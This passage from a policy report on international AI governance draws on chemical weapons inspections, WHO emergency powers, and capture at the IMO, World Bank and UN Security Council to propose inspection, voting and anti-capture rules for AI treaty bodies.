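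By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States. Tucker's workshop discussed why accusers hold back from requesting an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. The request has to contain precise information to be useful to inspectors, and that information may reveal an intelligence source. Many governments would take offence at a request made without private talks beforehand, but such talks give a violator time to remove evidence. And if the inspectors find nothing in 84 hours, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it.

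Disuse also makes it harder to request an inspection. In *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Bertha (2021) argues that the longer states wait, the more attention and expectation the first inspection will attract, so a disappointing result could discredit the procedure. Tucker's participants thought one or two inspections a year would be healthy. After nearly three decades without any, a request would look like a major escalation, even if the evidence was modest.

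States have meanwhile found less confrontational substitutes for challenge inspections. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used the same article's milder procedure, which gives a state ten days to answer questions. On 5 March they asked Russia about the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied on 13 March, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In November the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* asked the OPCW to identify who was responsible for using chemicals in Ukraine, again without requesting a challenge inspection.

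A power that nobody uses may still deter violations, but this one does not seem to have deterred Syria, which joined the convention in 2013. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of chemical weapons that Syria had never declared, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Greengarden (2019), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes a week after the chemical attack on Douma. They had little to lose by trying. But an OPCW team already in Damascus on the day of the strikes, with Syria's formal consent, needed another week to reach Douma, which is longer than the 108 hours the convention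 allows.

Missing practical arrangements would also slow a challenge inspection. In May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies. About a quarter had not arranged the two-year visas the convention requires. Money has since become a bigger problem. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mainly because the United States had not paid in full. It had used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December.

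### What this implies for AI inspections

Inspections under an AI treaty should not depend on one government accusing another. Inspectors could visit a fixed number of data centres at short notice each year, chosen by lottery so that a visit implied no suspicion. If they drew a tenth of the registered sites each year, any one site would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one visit in five years. The visits would also keep the inspectors in practice and make an inspection after an accusation seem less unusual.

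A lottery covers only the sites that inspectors know about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include challenge inspections among the ways to find hidden chips, alongside intelligence work, whistleblowers and records of power use. For known sites, they would at first give inspectors continuous physical access. Continuous access is far more intrusive, but no government has to decide whether to request it. Belfield's plan includes trial inspections of data centres, which could reveal missing visas and equipment before a real inspection needed them. A treaty could also allow deliveries of advanced chips to a country only after it had issued inspectors' visas and named an entry point.

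The chemical weapons timetable would be too slow for AI, because an operator could delete the records of a training run and copy the model elsewhere in much less than 108 hours. Inspectors would probably still find the hardware, since moving thousands of chips out of a building in that time would be difficult and conspicuous. Developers would need to keep tamper-evident records of training from the start, and the inspected state would have to preserve them from the moment it received notice.

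The rules that protect secrets also need to change. The chemical weapons treaty lets the inspected state cover electronic equipment and log off computers. This seldom prevents inspectors from finding a nerve agent, but the same measures at a data centre could hide everything they came to see. AI inspectors would need some way to check what the computers had been doing without copying the model or its users' data.

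### Mistakes, mission creep and loss of consent

Officials who act on early evidence will make mistakes. Suppose halting a harmless model does 1 unit of harm a day, while leaving a dangerous one in use does 20. An official should then order a halt whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Near that threshold, about 20 out of 21 halts will turn out to have been unnecessary, although each was the right decision at the time.

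Critics tend to judge emergency decisions by how they turned out. The WHO declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, and when the disease proved milder than feared, members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused it of exaggerating. In 2014 the WHO waited four and a half months after Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola before declaring an emergency. The earlier criticism may have made it more cautious. Anyone reviewing the use of an emergency power should therefore consider what the official knew at the time, and examine failures to act as closely as false alarms.

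Mission creep is a particular danger of tacit acceptance, because a procedure meant for technical details can be used to make much larger decisions. In October 2025, IMO members met to vote on a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, proposed as an amendment to an existing annex. The United States opposed the charge, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Part of the dispute was whether such an expensive measure should take effect by tacit acceptance. An AI body could face the same argument if its council banned a whole type of model by updating a testing annex.

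The usual reply is to limit the power to act quickly. The founding agreement can list the measures an official may take, such as suspending one model's release, and reserve new duties and permanent bans for the full membership. Sommerer and colleagues found that more delegation went with lower output, which is another reason for caution about broad powers. But a list that is too narrow won't cover new kinds of emergency, so members need a way to extend it by vote.

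Governments may also feel that others have bound them without their agreement, especially if their parliaments never debated the rule. The WHO's regulations let a state reject an amendment within a set period, which governments had recently cut from 18 months to 10. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, citing national sovereignty. This right kept the procedure voluntary, but its use left the country that had been the WHO's largest funder under different rules from most others. In an AI agreement, a refusal by the United States or China could make a limit pointless.

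### Expiry dates and later approval

Time limits make powers to act quickly easier for governments to accept, because a mistaken measure expires on its own and a government that dislikes a measure can wait for it to lapse. The WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. One draft AI treaty limits an emergency power to 30 days.

Renewal can become routine, however. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing its temporary recommendations eleven years later, although under the regulations they may not continue beyond the second annual assembly after the declaration. An expiry date is therefore a weak safeguard if the official who issued a measure can also extend it. A stricter clause would require a council vote for any extension and forbid the official from reissuing the same order without new evidence.

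A measure's survival then depends heavily on the majority needed to renew it. In the earlier example, each member of a 15-member council has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. If a measure needs renewing every six months and each vote is independent of the last, its chance of surviving four renewals is about 38 per cent under simple majority and less than 3 per cent under a two-thirds rule. Real governments usually vote as they did the time before, so these figures exaggerate the risk, but frequent renewal by a high majority still makes a measure more likely to lapse.

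Unanimous renewal also gives every member something to bargain with. The European Union's main economic sanctions on Russia had to be renewed every six months with every government's consent. In January 2025 Hungary withheld its consent until it received assurances about its energy supply.

Later approval is a more demanding safeguard than expiry, because members have to consider a measure soon after it takes effect. In urgent cases, some EU laws let the European Commission adopt a measure that applies at once. The Commission must submit it to a committee of member states within 14 days. If the committee votes against one of the more important kinds of measure, the Commission must repeal it immediately. A measure that isn't repealed normally lasts six months at most.

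The head of an AI body could halt a model's release for 30 days and call the council within one week. A simple majority of the council could lift the halt at any time, and extending it would also take a simple majority. If the council failed to meet, the halt would stand until day 30 and then lapse, so members who wanted to protect the developer could not end it early by staying away, and the head could not extend it alone.

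## Protecting the bodies from capture

An official who can halt a model's release for 30 days will probably hear from the developer within hours, and from the developer's home government soon afterwards. Much of that contact is legitimate, because the developer may know something that the official doesn't. It becomes capture if it keeps bending the body's decisions the same way. Powerful states, industries and an organisation's own staff can all do this, mostly through the same five channels. (A secondment is the loan of an employee, whose usual employer often goes on paying the salary.)

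| Channel | A powerful state | An industry | The organisation's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and seats | Offers aid for other members' votes, or threatens them | Puts employees in national delegations | Have no vote, but advise the chair on when to hold one |
| Funding | Earmarks money or withholds it | Pays for a programme, or for a small state's work | Favour projects that attract donors |
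| Expertise | Sends a large technical team | Supplies data that nobody else has | Know the files better than delegates who change every few years |
| Secondments | Lends officials who will return to their ministry | Lends engineers who will return to the company | Take jobs with those they used to oversee |
| Control of the agenda | Presses managers before a proposal reaches the council | Drafts a text for a friendly delegation to submit | Write the papers and choose the options in them |

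An international body cannot simply close these channels, because it needs money, specialists and somebody to write the agenda. Drafters have to decide which uses of them to forbid and which to allow as long as they are public.

### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

The best statistical evidence on capture by states comes from the UN Security Council. Five of its fifteen members are permanent. The General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms, and they cannot serve two terms in a row. A resolution needs nine votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need votes from at least four elected members. Because the elected seats rotate, researchers can compare the aid a country gets before, during and after its term.

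*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) estimates how much more American aid developing countries received when they held a seat, using data from 1946 to 2001. A seat was associated with a 59 per cent rise in aid, which would be worth roughly $16 million a year to the average country in the sample, which received about $26 million. This estimate is statistically weak, significant only at the 10 per cent level. The pattern across years is clearer. Members gained essentially nothing in the third of years when the *New York Times* mentioned the Council least, but their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent in the third when it mentioned the Council most. Controlling for income, which also shrank the sample, reduced that rise to about 110 per cent.

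The timing of the aid does not fit well with the idea that a seat attracts aid innocently, by drawing attention to a poor country's needs, or that a country gaining influence generally wins both the seat and the money. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, stayed up during the term and then fell back to about its old level. Countries also start campaigning for seats years ahead, so they can hardly arrange to be on the Council during a crisis.

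Aid from UN agencies also rose, but the average increase of 8 per cent was too small to distinguish from chance. In the busiest years, the increase was 53 per cent. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, seemed to account for the effect, and all its heads until then had been American.

International lenders show a similar pattern. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2006) found in *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* that temporary members of the council were about 20 per cent more likely to get a programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These programmes had fewer policy conditions, but the loans were no larger. The published version, *Global horse trading* (2009), extends the data to 197 countries and reaches the same main result. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found in *Development aid and international politics* that temporary members also received more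 World Bank projects, but not larger loans.

These studies looked at who held a seat. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, also looked at how members voted, using 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions. Members that voted with the United States every time in a given year received 42 per cent more American aid than countries off the Council, and their IMF and World Bank loans were 51 per cent larger. Members that disagreed even once received no significant increase. The earlier work averaged these two groups, which may explain why it found no effect on the size of loans. For the World Bank, however, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

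The United States also seems to have given aid directly to friendly countries, and through the lenders to less friendly ones, which voters and Congress might have objected to helping. It cut its aid to Ecuador during the country's 1991–92 term, for instance, but World Bank lending to Ecuador rose from $45 million in 1989 to $173 million in 1991.

### What the aid studies prove

Together, the studies are strong evidence that donors consider who sits on the Council. They do not prove that the money changed any particular vote, and none shows that a resolution passed or failed because of aid. A loyal member might have voted the same way without the money, and a government short of cash might have had its own reasons both to please Washington and to borrow from the IMF. The 2021 study controls for how similarly countries vote in the General Assembly, but it acknowledges that it cannot rule out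 other hidden causes.

Tanzania shows how ambiguous a single case can be. In 1975 it voted with the United States on every resolution that passed, and it signed an IMF loan with light conditions. The next year it backed three resolutions on which the United States abstained, and the IMF never paid out the loan. That looks like punishment, but the loan was only about $10 million, the IMF has publicly disputed the story, and direct American aid to Tanzania had tripled when it joined the Council.

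Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2010) found that political favouritism lowered the quality of World Bank projects only where the recipient's economy was already vulnerable.

The IMF and the World Bank were useful for rewarding votes in another organisation because they had something valuable to give. An AI body that distributes computing power or access to models would also have something valuable to give, and a state with influence over it could use those benefits to reward votes in a separate safety council. A published formula for sharing them out would make that harder.

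### Company employees in shipping delegations

The IMO attracts lobbying because a lot of money depends on its decisions about shipping. Prehn (2025) points out that a majority can adopt rules that states then enforce even against ships from countries that opposed the rules. The climate think tank InfluenceMap reported in *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) that 31 per cent of the nations at a recent environment committee meeting had business interests in their delegations. The IMO's spokesperson replied that choosing delegates was "an internal domestic matter for each member state" (The Ecologist, *UN shipping climate talks ‘captured by industry lobbyists’*). Its Secretary-General also rejected the report in a statement (Marine Link, *IMO Contests ‘Corporate Capture’ Report*, 2017).

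In *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, Psaraftis and Kontovas reviewed the delegate list for the April 2018 meeting at which the International Maritime Organization adopted its first climate strategy. They found industry representatives in several delegations.

| Delegation | Delegates | From industry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 10 | 4 from the shipowners' union | 40% |
| Denmark | 24 | 4 from the shipping company Maersk, 2 from the shipowners' association | 25% |
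| Brazil | 21 | 5 from the mining company Vale | 24% |
| Japan | 45 | 7 from the shipowners' association | 16% |

Shipowners' associations had another 47 people there as observers. DNV GL, which certifies ships, had ten, split between the German delegation, the Norwegian one and a trade association. Some company employees attended under the name of a professional body, so the list did not show who paid them. No rule prevented any of this. Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change* adds that company delegates can determine their government's position without being subject to conflict-of-interest rules or a code of conduct.

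Money is another channel for capture. A member's IMO dues depend mainly on the tonnage of the ships it registers, so five states with large registers, led by Panama and Liberia, supply 43.5 per cent of all dues. A private company based in the United States runs the Marshall Islands' register and helps represent the country at the IMO. InfluenceMap put the company's payments at about 10 per cent of the government's yearly revenue, not counting aid.

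Psaraftis and Kontovas nevertheless found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow climate rules. They objected that InfluenceMap marked down anyone who criticised a proposed measure, even on safety grounds. Greece, with the world's largest fleet, sent only ten people and submitted few papers. Environmental groups and their allies had 29 delegates under one umbrella organisation, more than every large shipping nation except Japan. These are fair points, but they relied heavily on their own experience of the meetings, and delegate numbers don't measure influence. Comparing the adopted rules with the texts each lobby submitted would be a better test.

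Later events complicated the accusation against industry. In April 2025, 63 states supported a charge on ships' emissions and 16 opposed it. By October, the United States had threatened the charge's supporters, especially developing countries, with tariffs and sanctions, according to *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025). WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* also reports threats of visa restrictions. IMO members then voted to postpone the decision, with 21 abstaining. Talks in December 2026 also ended without a decision, delaying any charge until 2029 at the earliest, according to Marine Link's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*.

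Both times, the International Chamber of Shipping said it was disappointed and wanted certainty. InfluenceMap had accused this industry body of leading the resistance in 2017. The Chamber may have lobbied differently in private, but on the public record, powerful governments did far more than shipping companies to stop this measure. Drafters who guarded only against corporate lobbyists would have missed the main source of pressure.

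### Who advised the WHO on influenza

In 2009 the WHO faced accusations that drug companies had influenced it through its experts. When it declared swine flu a pandemic that June, some governments had to buy vaccines under contracts they had signed years earlier, so manufacturers stood to make money from the declaration. The WHO kept secret the names of the experts who advised on it, saying this protected them from outside pressure.

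A year later, journalists from the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated the WHO's 2004 guidance on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. They found that three scientists who had helped prepare it had also done paid work for companies that made such products. The WHO had asked its experts to declare their interests but had not published the declarations.

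Two inquiries came to different conclusions. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly found in June 2010 that the WHO had overstated the threat, and criticised its secrecy. A committee of outside experts under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it also criticised the WHO for hiding the advisers' names and handling their conflicts of interest poorly. The WHO had set up this second inquiry, which gave critics a reason to discount it.

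The WHO's pandemic declaration is easy to explain without corporate influence. Its definition of a pandemic depended on how widely a virus was spreading, and by June 2009, 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases. Corporate influence is harder to rule out in the advice on antiviral drugs. Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of Tamiflu, and a 2014 review of the full trial data found that it shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, with no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Experts without company ties might have given the same advice in 2004, when much of that data was unpublished. Because the WHO had hidden the conflicts of interest, it could not easily show that they had made no difference.

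The WHO published the advisers' names in August 2010 and has named the members of later emergency committees from the start. Secrecy had not protected the advisers from suspicion, and it may not have protected them from lobbying either, since a company that already employed an expert could ask that expert whether they were on the committee.

### A default in favour of mining

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company first needs a state to sponsor it. Its plan then goes to the Legal and Technical Commission, whose expert members the Authority's Council elects. If the Commission recommends approval, the 36 states on the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

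The chambers make rejection even harder than the two-thirds rule alone does. The chambers for large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters have only four members each. Rejecting a plan takes a majority in every chamber, which means three votes in a chamber of four, so two investor states can save a plan that the other 34 members want to reject.

Industrialised countries obtained this rule in 1994 because they feared that a hostile majority would block their companies for political reasons. The rule protects against that, but it also means that anyone who wins over the Commission is close to getting the decision they want. The Commission holds most of its meetings in private. Its members are not allowed to have a financial interest in seabed mining, yet scientists from state agencies that hold exploration contracts have served on it.

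Companies can also gain influence through the small states that sponsor them. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. In February 2019 the firm's chief executive addressed the Council from Nauru's seat. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that the Authority's staff had given the company data on valuable sites meant for developing countries. The Authority denied wrongdoing. In 2023 the German government accused Michael Lodge, the Secretary-General, of resisting members who wanted to slow down approvals. Lodge rejected the accusation. The next year the members elected Leticia Carvalho of Brazil to replace him, by 79 votes to 34.

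This record does not prove that the company captured the Authority. In April 2025 the company applied for a permit from the United States, which is not a member of the Authority, and by the end of that year the Council had still not finished the rules for commercial mining. But the approval procedure would be a poor model for AI. The table shows how many votes a developer would need on a council of 15 to get permission for a risky release, and how many its opponents would need to stop it.

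| Rule, if all 15 members vote | Votes needed to obtain approval | Votes needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority must approve | 8 | 8 |
| Two-thirds must approve | 10 | 6 |
| Everyone must approve | 15 | 1 |
| Approved unless two-thirds reject it | 6 | 10 |

Under the last rule, a developer with three friendly governments would need to persuade only three more. The default should therefore risk the mistake that is easier to undo. An inspection can go ahead unless members stop it, as under the chemical weapons treaty, because an unnecessary inspection does limited harm. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published it for download, so its release should wait until members vote to approve it.

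### When staff change the results

Staff rarely need a vote to influence a decision, because they prepare what the members see. The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China's support mattered. The Bank later hired a law firm to investigate, which found that aides to the Bank's leaders had pressed the ranking's staff to improve China's position. After changes to the data, China ranked 78th instead of 85th.

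Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings. The IMF's board, which had since appointed her to run the Fund, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

By the law firm's account, this was capture by both staff and a state. Managers changed their own experts' work to please China, whose money they wanted, and China apparently didn't have to cast a vote or make a threat. In their study of Security Council votes, Dreher and colleagues describe a milder form, in which IMF and World Bank managers shape their proposals in advance to avoid American opposition, so the boards seldom have to vote against the United States. Staff also have their own interests, such as larger budgets, but the political scientist Ranjit Lall finds that interference by states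 is the greater threat to an organisation's performance.

A body that scored AI models for safety would be open to the same pressure whenever it needed money from a model's home country. It could protect itself by having testers file their scores with an outside auditor before managers saw them. Managers could still correct errors, but they would have to explain the changes publicly.

### One target or many

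A single body is cheaper to lobby, as Cihon and colleagues point out, but several bodies favour those who can afford to attend them all. Psaraftis and Kontovas estimate that bringing more than 40 delegates from Japan to London for a week of shipping talks costs about $150,000, or roughly $3,500 each. If six AI bodies each held three one-week meetings a year, sending one person to every meeting would cost about $63,000 in travel at that rate. Sending a team of five would cost $315,000, which a leading AI developer could easily afford.

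The number of bodies also affects what lobbying can achieve. Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance of winning over any one body, independently of the others. If a new restriction needs the approval of one body, the company has a 20 per cent chance of stopping it. If three bodies must all approve the restriction, the company needs to win over only one of them, and its chance rises to 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). But if the company needs all three bodies to approve a release, its chance of winning them all over is 0.8 per cent (0.2³).

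Extra approvals therefore help whoever wants to block a decision. A designer worried about capture by AI companies could require several independent approvals to release a dangerous system and only one to tighten a safety limit. The approvals have to be independent, though, because three bodies that all rely on the same company's test results are not much harder to mislead than one.

### The advantages of AI companies

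AI companies control more of what regulators need than shipowners or drug makers do. A government with no large computing cluster of its own may be unable to repeat a developer's safety tests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them.

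Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) observe in *Global AI governance* that the companies also have the least to gain from strict standards. They give the example of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies set up with academics and campaign groups in 2016. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020 after concluding that the partnership had not changed its corporate members' attitudes.

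Companies have taken part in most of the recent international initiatives, for instance by signing the Paris Call, and WAICO may accept their donations. The safety institutes test unreleased models mainly under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked a finding could give them less access next time. A legal right of access would remove that threat.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, shows the reach and limits of AI companies' influence. Independent experts led the drafting and about a thousand people and organisations took part, but the developers had their own workshops with the drafters. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Meta then refused to sign the finished code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies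 were evidently dissatisfied with the code, but this doesn't show how much stricter it would have been without the developers' influence.

The UN's scientific panel has firmer protection. Under the 2025 resolution that created it, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial and professional conflicts of interest. No more than two of the 40 members may share an affiliation, which limits any company to two employees on the panel. But a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's money or computers is counted as affiliated with the university, so the limit's effectiveness depends on what members disclose.

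### Compulsory dues

Compulsory dues (assessed contributions) should make an organisation less dependent on donors who fund only the work they favour. By 2020–21, dues supplied only about 16 per cent of the WHO's budget, and donors earmarked most of the rest. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in stages to half of the core budget by 2030–31.

Dues do not stop a large payer from threatening to withhold money. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut American payments to the UN unless members received votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The General Assembly kept one vote per state, but in 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which in practice gave the United States a veto.

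The UN caps each member's share of the budget at 22 per cent, which reduces any one funder's power but still leaves a large shortfall if a member paying that share stops. At the OPCW, such a member would owe about €18 million a year, more than twice the reserve that the organisation had used up by November 2026.

Dues based on shipping tonnage made the IMO depend on states with large ship registers. Dues based on computing power would likewise make an AI regulator depend on the countries it most needed to restrain, so national income would be a safer basis. A body could still accept company money for training courses, but not for testing or standards.

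### Keeping an industry out or giving it a seat

The WHO's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, has the strictest barrier against an industry. In 2000, an expert inquiry found from cigarette companies' own documents that the companies had secretly tried for years to undermine the WHO's work. Article 5.3 of the treaty therefore requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. Under guidelines from 2008, governments should meet tobacco companies only when necessary, do so openly and refuse partnerships with them.

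The barrier means that officials must justify contact with the industry, but it hasn't kept the companies away. Reuters reported in 2017, using internal documents, that Philip Morris International had run a campaign to influence delegations to the treaty's conferences. In 2018 the parties called on delegations to declare links with the industry. Governments have also closed some sessions to the public to keep lobbyists out, which makes it harder for citizens to see what their delegates are doing.

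Such a complete barrier would not work for AI, because inspectors need developers to show them systems that exist nowhere else, whereas health officials can study smoking without help from cigarette makers. A partial barrier would still be useful. Companies could submit evidence and answer questions in public, then leave the room while members drafted and voted. The WHO similarly decided in 2016 not to accept staff seconded from companies. An AI body that followed this rule would need to pay engineers well enough to hire them outright, and to make them wait before joining a developer they had tested.

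Transparency International's *UN shipping agency climate goals at risk* proposes that the IMO set rules on who may sit in a delegation and create an ethics office to investigate breaches. Governments would resist letting an outside office choose their delegates. They might more readily accept a rule requiring delegates to disclose their employer and anyone else who pays them, which would have exposed the hidden affiliations in the shipping talks.

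The opposite approach is to give industry votes. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates, two from its government, one from employers and one from workers. Employers have a quarter of the votes, and a new convention needs two-thirds, so they cannot block one alone. Giving employers votes makes their influence visible, and the workers' votes balance it. The arrangement can still cause delay, as in 2012, when employers would not agree on which countries a committee should examine for breaking labour standards, and it examined none. AI has no group as well organised as trade unions to balance the developers, so giving companies a quarter of the votes in an AI body would be riskier.

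### Public votes and secret ballots

Publishing votes lets citizens and researchers see whether a government has voted against its stated position. Nobody could have compared Security Council members' votes with their loans if the votes had been secret. But a state that pays for votes can also use the public record to check that it got them, and a state that makes threats can use it to decide whom to punish. Secret ballots would have made the American threats at the IMO harder to carry out, but they would also have let governments secretly vote against what they had told voters at home.

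A sensible approach is to choose people, such as the head of the secretariat or members of an expert commission, by secret ballot and to adopt rules by open vote. States that expect threats over an open vote can partly protect each other by announcing their positions together, since punishing forty governments is much harder than punishing one.

### Outside reviewers

The inquiries into the WHO and the World Bank began only after journalists or staff raised the alarm. A permanent reviewer can start earlier. The World Bank has had an Inspection Panel since 1993. It hears complaints from people who say a project has harmed them, and it reports to the board rather than to management. For an AI body, the full assembly could appoint the reviewer for a single fixed term, so that neither the council nor the secretariat could reward a favorable report with reappointment.

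The reviewer's main task would be to compare the technical staff's recommendations with the council's decisions. Suppose the council overrules its staff three times, each time to the benefit of the same one of two rival blocs. If each bloc were equally likely to benefit, there would be a one in eight chance of that bloc benefiting all three times, so this would prove little. The chance of that bloc benefiting in at least ten of twelve cases would be only about 2 per cent, but a council that overruled its staff twice a year would take six years to produce twelve cases, which is too long to wait given how fast AI changes. The reviewer would therefore also need access to drafts and correspondence, to see who proposed each change and what reason they gave.

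## Checking whether the written rules will hold in practice

Members of an international body can ignore the voting rules, deadlines and protections against capture in its founding agreement, however sensible those are. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) compared 53 organisations and found that those with more independence in practice performed better, while the independence granted by their written rules made no detectable difference. This finding is the most serious challenge to the idea that structure decides performance.

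Lall's explanation is that governments' interests change after they found an organisation. At the start they share a goal, so they agree to rules that protect it. Later, when a decision threatens one government's exporters or allies, that government has a reason to interfere. No court or police force can reliably make it respect the founding agreement, and amending the agreement usually takes a large majority, so it works around the rules. Lall considers this a bigger danger than staff who pursue their own aims, because officials who want a larger budget or more influence usually have to show that their organisation works.

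### How Lall measured performance and autonomy

Lall defines an organisation as performing well if it achieves its stated objectives, uses money efficiently and responds to a wide range of people with a stake in its work. The ratings come from assessments by the British, Australian, Swedish, Dutch and Danish governments between 2008 and 2013. The British and Australian assessments each covered 41 of the 53 organisations and scored six aspects of their work, including results, attention to cost, and transparency.

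Policy autonomy is an organisation's ability to choose which problems to work on, and what to do about them, without interference from states. Lall scored it from 0 to 6, with up to one point for each of these conditions:

1. The staff propose new policies.
2. The staff draft the budget.
3. The staff prepare the agenda for the governing bodies.
4. The governing bodies decide by majority. A special majority earns half a point and unanimity earns nothing.
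5. Contributions come from companies, charities or others besides states.
6. The organisation earns income of its own, for instance from fees or investments.

Lall scored each of the 53 organisations twice, once for autonomy on paper and once for autonomy in practice. The first score came from the organisation's constitution and rules of procedure. The second came from a survey of the organisations' heads, which covered the first four conditions, and from the organisations' accounts, which covered the last two.

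The correlation between the two scores was 0.35, so differences in one account for about 12 per cent of the differences in the other. In nearly a third of the organisations, the scores differed by at least two points. The table compares how well each score predicts the average rating, after controlling for the organisation's age, staff numbers and field offices. The ranges are calculated from Lall's standard errors.

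| | Autonomy in practice | Autonomy on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) for each extra point of autonomy | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Approximate 95% range for that change | 0.05 to 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.06 |
| Variation in ratings that the whole model explains | 22% | 3% |
| Versions of the ratings, out of six, with a statistically significant link | 5 | 0 |

An organisation with two more points of autonomy in practice would therefore be rated about 0.22 higher, a large difference. The result for written rules is less conclusive than it looks, because the range still includes an effect about half as large as that of autonomy in practice.

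The score for practice also includes several of the choices that drafters make, such as majority voting and staff control of the agenda, provided that members let these rules work in practice. The study is therefore a reason not to rely on the text alone, but it gives no reason to disregard voting rules.

### Two food agencies

Lall examined two UN bodies in Rome more closely. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) works to reduce hunger and improve farming, and the World Food Programme (WFP) delivers food aid. Both have nearly universal membership, a smaller council elected for three-year terms and, at the time of the study, about 4,000 full-time staff. Their written rules give the staff similar powers.

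| | FAO | WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1945 | 1962 |
| Who drafts the programme and budget, on paper | The head of the staff | The head of the staff |
| Who does so in practice | Committees of government delegates | The staff |
| How the council decides in practice | Almost always by consensus, even on some matters that require a two-thirds vote | Usually by consensus, but often by majority on politically sensitive matters |
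| Contributions from non-state sources | 12% | 15% |
| Partners' combined spending, compared with the agency's own | 7 times | 82 times |
| Share of spending on administration | About 20% | 7% |
| Average rating among 50 organisations | Fifth lowest | Eighth highest |

Food-exporting countries interfered with the FAO from the beginning. In 1946 they blocked a plan for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. In 1954 they got the council to endorse guidelines against food aid that displaced commercial imports. From 1980, rich members that disliked the demands of the developing-country majority cut, delayed or withheld their contributions.

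The WFP resisted its largest donor, the United States, more successfully. During the Cold War, its staff won approval for projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal American opposition. In most of these cases the United States chose not to block consensus because it expected to lose a majority vote. The written rule on majority voting therefore affected the outcome even though nobody had to use it, which is evidence that formal design matters. Lall mentions this only in a footnote.

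The WFP and the FAO have similar governing bodies, but differences in their work and funding make them less closely matched. The WFP moves food, so its results are easy to count, and food and transport are so expensive that administration is bound to be a small share of its spending. The FAO mostly collects data, gives advice and develops standards. FAO members pay compulsory dues, while the WFP depends on voluntary donations.

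The WFP's independence has limits too. Every head from 1992 to 2025 was American. The agency received nearly half of its money from the United States in 2024, and in 2025 it planned to cut 25 to 30 per cent of its staff after donations fell sharply. Staff could do little about a donor's decision to give less, even though they could resist the same donor's wishes about Cuba.

### Would an AI body have real autonomy?

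Lall identifies technically complex work as one of two sources of autonomy in practice, because governments that don't understand a policy find it hard to draft an alternative or see who will lose from it. More than half of the WFP's senior managers had a graduate qualification in engineering or business administration, while only one senior manager at the FAO had one in agricultural science or public health. Across the sample, organisations whose staff did their own research scored about 0.7 points higher on autonomy in practice.

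Few governments can test an advanced model themselves, so most would find it hard to challenge the technical work of an international body's staff. The United States and China would find it much easier. Technical complexity also protects a testing method more than it protects a limit on training, because any minister can see which country's companies a limit would stop. It doesn't protect the staff's work from challenges by developers, who know more about their models than any international staff would.

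Lall's later book, *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), describes this source of autonomy slightly differently, as tasks that are costly for states to monitor. AI inspections only partly fit that description. Most members could not watch an inspector at work in a distant data centre, but the host government could have an official in the room.

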